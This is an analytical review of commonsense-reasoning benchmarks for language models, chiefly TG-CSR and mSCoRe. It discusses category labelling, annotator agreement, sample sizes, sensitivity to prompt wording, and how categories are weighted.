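The five annotators agreed well on time, space and events. All of them assigned the sentence about a chicken existing before the egg it lays to both time and events. Nearly every comparison scored below 70% on physical entities, sets, and classes and instances. Agreement on world states and values was in between.

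Physical entities was among the three least reliable categories, but TG-CSR includes it. Activities, goals and scheduling were not in the experiment. Santos and colleagues treat them as kinds of events, but good agreement on whether a sentence concerns an event doesn't show that people can tell an activity from a goal. The researchers included emotions, the ninth category, because they wanted at least one psychological subject. The annotators in 2021 had found sentences about emotions hard to categorize, though emotions was not one of their options.

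TG-CSR left out two categories, sets and classes, which some annotators could hardly tell apart. Omitting them makes the labels more reliable, but they cover much of what Ilievski and colleagues call taxonomic knowledge, which people use all the time.

### How a question gets its category

Each TG-CSR question belongs to a short story. In one of the four, Fred and Linda are planning a week of camping and hiking in New Hampshire. The benchmark's developers looked for questions whose answers would fall under a given category. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, list examples for every category, including these:

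| Category | Question | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| time | how long it takes to set up a small tent | 1 hour, 9 days, 5 minutes |
| space | where a hiker should carry a water bottle | in a backpack, in a coat pocket, 1000 feet |
| physical entities | what the couple might carry on a day hike | water bottle, mosquito repellent, a cooler |
| emotions | how Linda will feel if she meets a bear | fear, upset, happy |
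| values | how many people can sleep in a small tent | 2, 1, 9 |

The developers often disagreed about where a question belonged, especially between time, activities and scheduling. They settled this by categorizing each question by its kind of answer. For example, a question about when to do something counts as time if the answer is "10:00 AM", but could count as activities if the answer is "after eating breakfast".

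The rule makes labels consistent, but it bases them on the form of the answer, which may differ from the knowledge needed to reach it. The water-bottle question counts as space because its answers are places and distances, but it tests knowledge of typical locations and requires no spatial reasoning. In another story, Chloe has always wanted to see Paris and then drops France from her trip. The question about how she feels counts as emotions, but a reader must first work out what she wanted, which is knowledge of goals.

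The developers pooled the answers to all the questions in a category and, for each question, asked whether each answer in the pool fits. A question can have several right answers. Pooling should make it hard to succeed without reading the question, since an answer that is wrong for one question may be right for another. But it also means that some options are the wrong kind of thing. A model can reject "1000 feet" as a place for a bottle without knowing anything about hiking.

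### TG-CSR's size and results

Each story in *TG-CSR* has two to five questions per category, with eight to twelve options each (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023). Kejriwal and colleagues count 2,379 prompts, but about half are the same question-and-answer pairs rewritten as true-or-false sentences, which leaves 1,192 distinct pairs. At about ten options per question, the pairs come from roughly 120 questions, or 13 per category.

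Thirteen questions are too few for a reliable score on one category. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the usual 95% margin is about 22 percentage points either way. Counting each pair separately gives about 130 judgements per category and a margin of about 7 points, but judgements about the same question aren't independent, so the true margin is between the two. Reducing the margin to 5 points at 80% accuracy would take about 250 independent questions per category, or more than 2,200 for all nine.

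Santos and colleagues tested four versions of T0, a family of openly available models with 3 or 11 billion parameters, on 173 pairs from the story about Chloe. The best version had an F1 score of 0.603, compared with 0.799 for people and 0.35 for random guessing. The other three scored 0.15, 0.08 and zero, and the one that scored zero never correctly answered "yes". All the models were strongly biased towards answering "no", so the low scores may reflect that bias more than a lack of knowledge about holidays.

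When the researchers let the best model write its own answers, many were sensible. For example, it said Chloe would be "upset", which was not an option but fits well with "frustrated" and "angry".

The 2022 paper gives no scores by category, although the benchmark was built mainly to test by category. A reviewer for the *Semantic Web Journal* objected to this the same year, when the journal rejected a version titled *A Theoretically-Grounded Benchmark for the Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, by Santos, Shen and colleagues. Another reviewer doubted that good results on only four topics could show that a model had learned common sense.

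Anyone can now calculate the missing scores, because the 2023 release includes the category and the official answer for every pair. But this also means that the test answers, which were originally going to be withheld, could be in the training data of any later model. The noise audit compares the stories and the two question formats, and reports that language models had scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 by 2024. The top of that range is about the human score from 2022, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart.

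### mSCoRe: ten skills named by a model

Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen (2025), in *mSCoRe*, built a benchmark that labels the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. They drew their ten skills partly from work by Do and colleagues on what makes knowledge commonsense and partly from categories on Wikipedia:

- **Logical:** inductive, deductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the likeliest explanation)
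- **Contextual:** analogical, counterfactual, probabilistic, temporal and spatial reasoning
- **Social and ethical:** social and moral reasoning

Their starting questions came from two collections. One is mCSQA, a multilingual relative of CommonsenseQA that also draws on ConceptNet. The other, CultureBank, gathers descriptions of social behaviour in different cultures from TikTok and Reddit. The researchers used language models to process each question in four stages:

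1. A small model scored the questions on how far they rely on common sense, how complex they are and how easily they could grow. For the social questions it also scored how culturally distinctive they are.
2. A larger model wrote some background and a chain of reasoning steps. Each step has one skill label, a short explanation and a list of the options it rules out.
3. The model made the question harder by adding detail to the background, one plausible wrong option and one step that rules it out. Repeating this stage raises the difficulty by one level each time.
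4. The model folded the background into the question itself, so that the solver has to supply some of the unstated knowledge.

The general part covers English, German, French, Chinese and Japanese, with 200 questions per language at each of four levels. The social part brings the total to 5,600 items, but these were developed from 1,400 starting questions, so the benchmark's variety is closer to that of 1,400 items than 5,600.

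The table shows the accuracy of three models on the general part at the easiest and hardest of the four levels.

| Language | GPT-4o | o1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.5% → 71.5% | 82.5% → 72.0% | 78.5% → 70.0% |
| German | 75.0% → 67.5% | 75.0% → 67.5% | 75.5% → 73.0% |
| French | 78.0% → 63.5% | 80.5% → 61.0% | 78.5% → 64.0% |
| Chinese | 80.5% → 65.5% | 64.5% → 53.0% | 80.0% → 67.0% |
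| Japanese | 82.0% → 79.5% | 80.5% → 73.0% | 82.0% → 78.0% |

Each figure is based on 200 questions, so the margin of error is about six points, and most differences between languages at the easiest level could be chance. The drops in French and Chinese are larger than that. Harder reasoning is one possible cause, but each level also adds a wrong option, which lowers the score expected from guessing, and each time the model rewrites a question it may make the official answer wrong. Having people answer a sample of questions at every level would show how much of the drop comes from faulty questions. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have an advantage on questions it helped to write.

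### Skills used and skills tested

Although mSCoRe labels skills, its main results show how often each skill appears in the reasoning, not how accurate models are on each one. In the reference answers to general questions, deductive steps are the most common, and analogical and probabilistic steps become more frequent as difficulty rises. OpenAI's o1 relied on deduction and listed about three steps at every difficulty level. Ngo and colleagues suggest that this rigidity explains why its scores fall as questions get harder.

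The evidence for that is weak. A model wrote the reference steps, so o1 may only have labelled its steps differently. Also, o1 reasons in hidden text before it replies, so the three steps it lists may not be the ones it used.

The labels also overlap. Working out how a plate can lie relative to a tablecloth is both spatial reasoning and deduction. A step can have only one label, so if steps like this are usually labelled "deductive", spatial reasoning will look rare even in a benchmark that often requires it. Ngo and colleagues define spatial reasoning as visualising and manipulating objects in space, but their example is that social media platforms capture attention through strategic layouts, which is very different from the tests of compass directions and containment.

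Changing the list of skills in the prompt also changed the scores. The next table gives accuracy on the social questions at the hardest of the four levels.

| Skills that the prompt asked for | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all ten | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| only the three logical skills | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| three broad groups, including social | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| none, only step-by-step reasoning | 40.3% | 45.3% |

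Ngo and colleagues conclude that a finer list helps by encouraging models to consider more kinds of reasoning. But o1 scored ten points higher with a list of three logical skills than with a list of three broad groups, even though the logical list leaves out social reasoning. Perhaps any specific instruction helped o1 organise its answer in the way the question writers expected. Whatever the cause, a benchmark can't give a stable measure of a skill if rewording the prompt can move its score by 25 points.

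*BrainBench* (2026), another benchmark of commonsense reasoning, reports scores by category for a range of models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly overall. The average across models was 95.0% on the easiest category, intuitions about scale and growth, but only 40% on the two hardest. No model was strong in every category or weak in every category. A benchmark designed by type should show differences of this size, which an overall score hides.

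### A shared vocabulary for labels

Even well-labelled benchmarks are hard to compare if each uses its own labels. In 2020, Santos and colleagues proposed the MCS Benchmark Ontology, a common vocabulary for describing commonsense benchmarks. MCS stands for Machine Common Sense, the program of the American defence research agency DARPA that funded the work. The ontology splits each benchmark item into standard parts, such as the context, question, options and correct choice, and records which benchmark the item belongs to.

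They wrote a program that converts benchmarks into this format and a prototype tool for browsing them. With the questions in one format, a researcher could find every question on logical reasoning, whichever benchmark it came from. Benchmark makers might eventually use the tool to see which kinds of reasoning have too few questions.

However, the search works only where somebody has labelled the questions, and CycIC was the only surveyed benchmark with such labels. The common format leaves the harder part of the problem, labelling the questions, still to be done.

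A year later, the annotation experiment tested whether people could assign the category labels. The researchers hoped a program might eventually do this automatically, but concluded that they first had to reduce disagreement among the human annotators.

TG-CSR adopted only part of its developers' own 2020 proposal. It gives every question a category label, which the other benchmarks lacked. But its developers wrote the data in spreadsheets and converted it to an ordinary file format, and a journal reviewer complained that it made no explicit use of semantic standards, the shared formats on which the proposal relied. mSCoRe and Benchmark Profiling each list ten skills, but the two lists match poorly. Both include spatial and temporal reasoning, but mSCoRe has no skill for working with numbers and Benchmark Profiling has no moral reasoning. Storing both sets of labels in a shared file format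 would not by itself make them comparable.

### Can the labels be trusted?

In mSCoRe, a model wrote the reasoning steps and labelled them, and the main results don't compare its labels with labels from people. That comparison matters because the model had access to the correct answers, and *SkillEval* found that a model's skill labels changed a great deal once it was given the solution.

Human labels are imperfect too, as the five annotators' trouble with physical entities showed. A reasonable safeguard is to have several people label a sample and publish their agreement for each category. Researchers could then merge or redefine the categories on which people disagree, instead of dropping them and losing the knowledge they cover.

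Disagreement about the answers can also distort scores by category. Kejriwal and colleagues asked five online workers to judge whether each of 2,000 sentences from another benchmark, ComVE, was plausible. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and the workers split three to two on the other 254. The researchers tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. Measured against the majority view, it scored 95% where all the workers agreed and 70% where they split three to two. Its score on the split sentences was 76% when measured against ComVE's official answers.

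If one category contained more of these disputed questions, a model would score poorly in that category even if it reasoned as people do. TG-CSR's developers disagreed about what to pack in a suitcase and whether to bring wine to a picnic, and they removed the questions they could not agree on. The 2023 release includes all six annotators' ratings, so researchers can check whether disagreement is concentrated in particular categories.

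### Questions written to order

A question written to fill a category may sound unnatural. One of the journal's reviewers raised this about TG-CSR, whose guidelines narrowly controlled the form of the questions, and noted that odd wording might lower a language model's score for reasons unrelated to common sense. In the noise audit, individual annotators typically matched the majority of the other five on more than 85% of the pairs, which suggests that people understood the questions. But people may cope with stilted wording better than models do. Researchers could test this by rewriting a sample in ordinary language and comparing models' scores on the two versions.

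Everyday problems also rarely stay within one category. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) tests models on cases from a detective board game, which are long stories that mix several kinds of reasoning. The cases run from 1,900 to 4,000 words, and the solver receives the evidence gradually and answers in free text. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the lowest quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%.

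A mixed test like this is closer to ordinary reasoning, but it gives less information about why a model fails. Leelawat and Griffin looked for features of the cases that favoured people or models and found few. Models did worse on the longer cases, and reasoning models had an advantage in inductive reasoning early on, when there was little evidence.

The two designs work best together. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of separate questions about space and 80% of those about emotions. If its mistakes are independent, it should correctly answer about 64% of the questions that need both kinds of knowledge. A much lower score would suggest that the model has both kinds but can't combine them, a weakness that separate tests would miss.

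### Equal shares and real needs

Giving every category the same number of questions is a convenient choice, but it implies that all of them matter equally. People who use a model to plan journeys need knowledge of space and time more than people who ask it about quarrels with friends. The weights can change which model looks better, as this invented example shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
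| space | 90% | 70% |
| emotions | 60% | 75% |
| average with equal weights | 75% | 72.5% |
| average if four in five requests concern emotions | 66% | 74% |

TG-CSR takes its categories from a theory, so the number of questions in each doesn't show how often people need that kind of reasoning. mSCoRe comes somewhat closer to real use because its social questions start from situations that people described online. But its filtering favoured complex and culturally distinctive situations, and the situations people post about may differ from those in which they want a model's help. The posts therefore can't show how much weight each kind of reasoning should get.

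To find weights, researchers could take a random sample of the requests people send to a model, have several people label the everyday knowledge each one needs, and count how often each kind comes up. The weights would differ between groups of users and change over time, so a benchmark doesn't need one fixed set. If its makers publish a score for every category, each based on enough questions to be reliable, users can apply their own weights.
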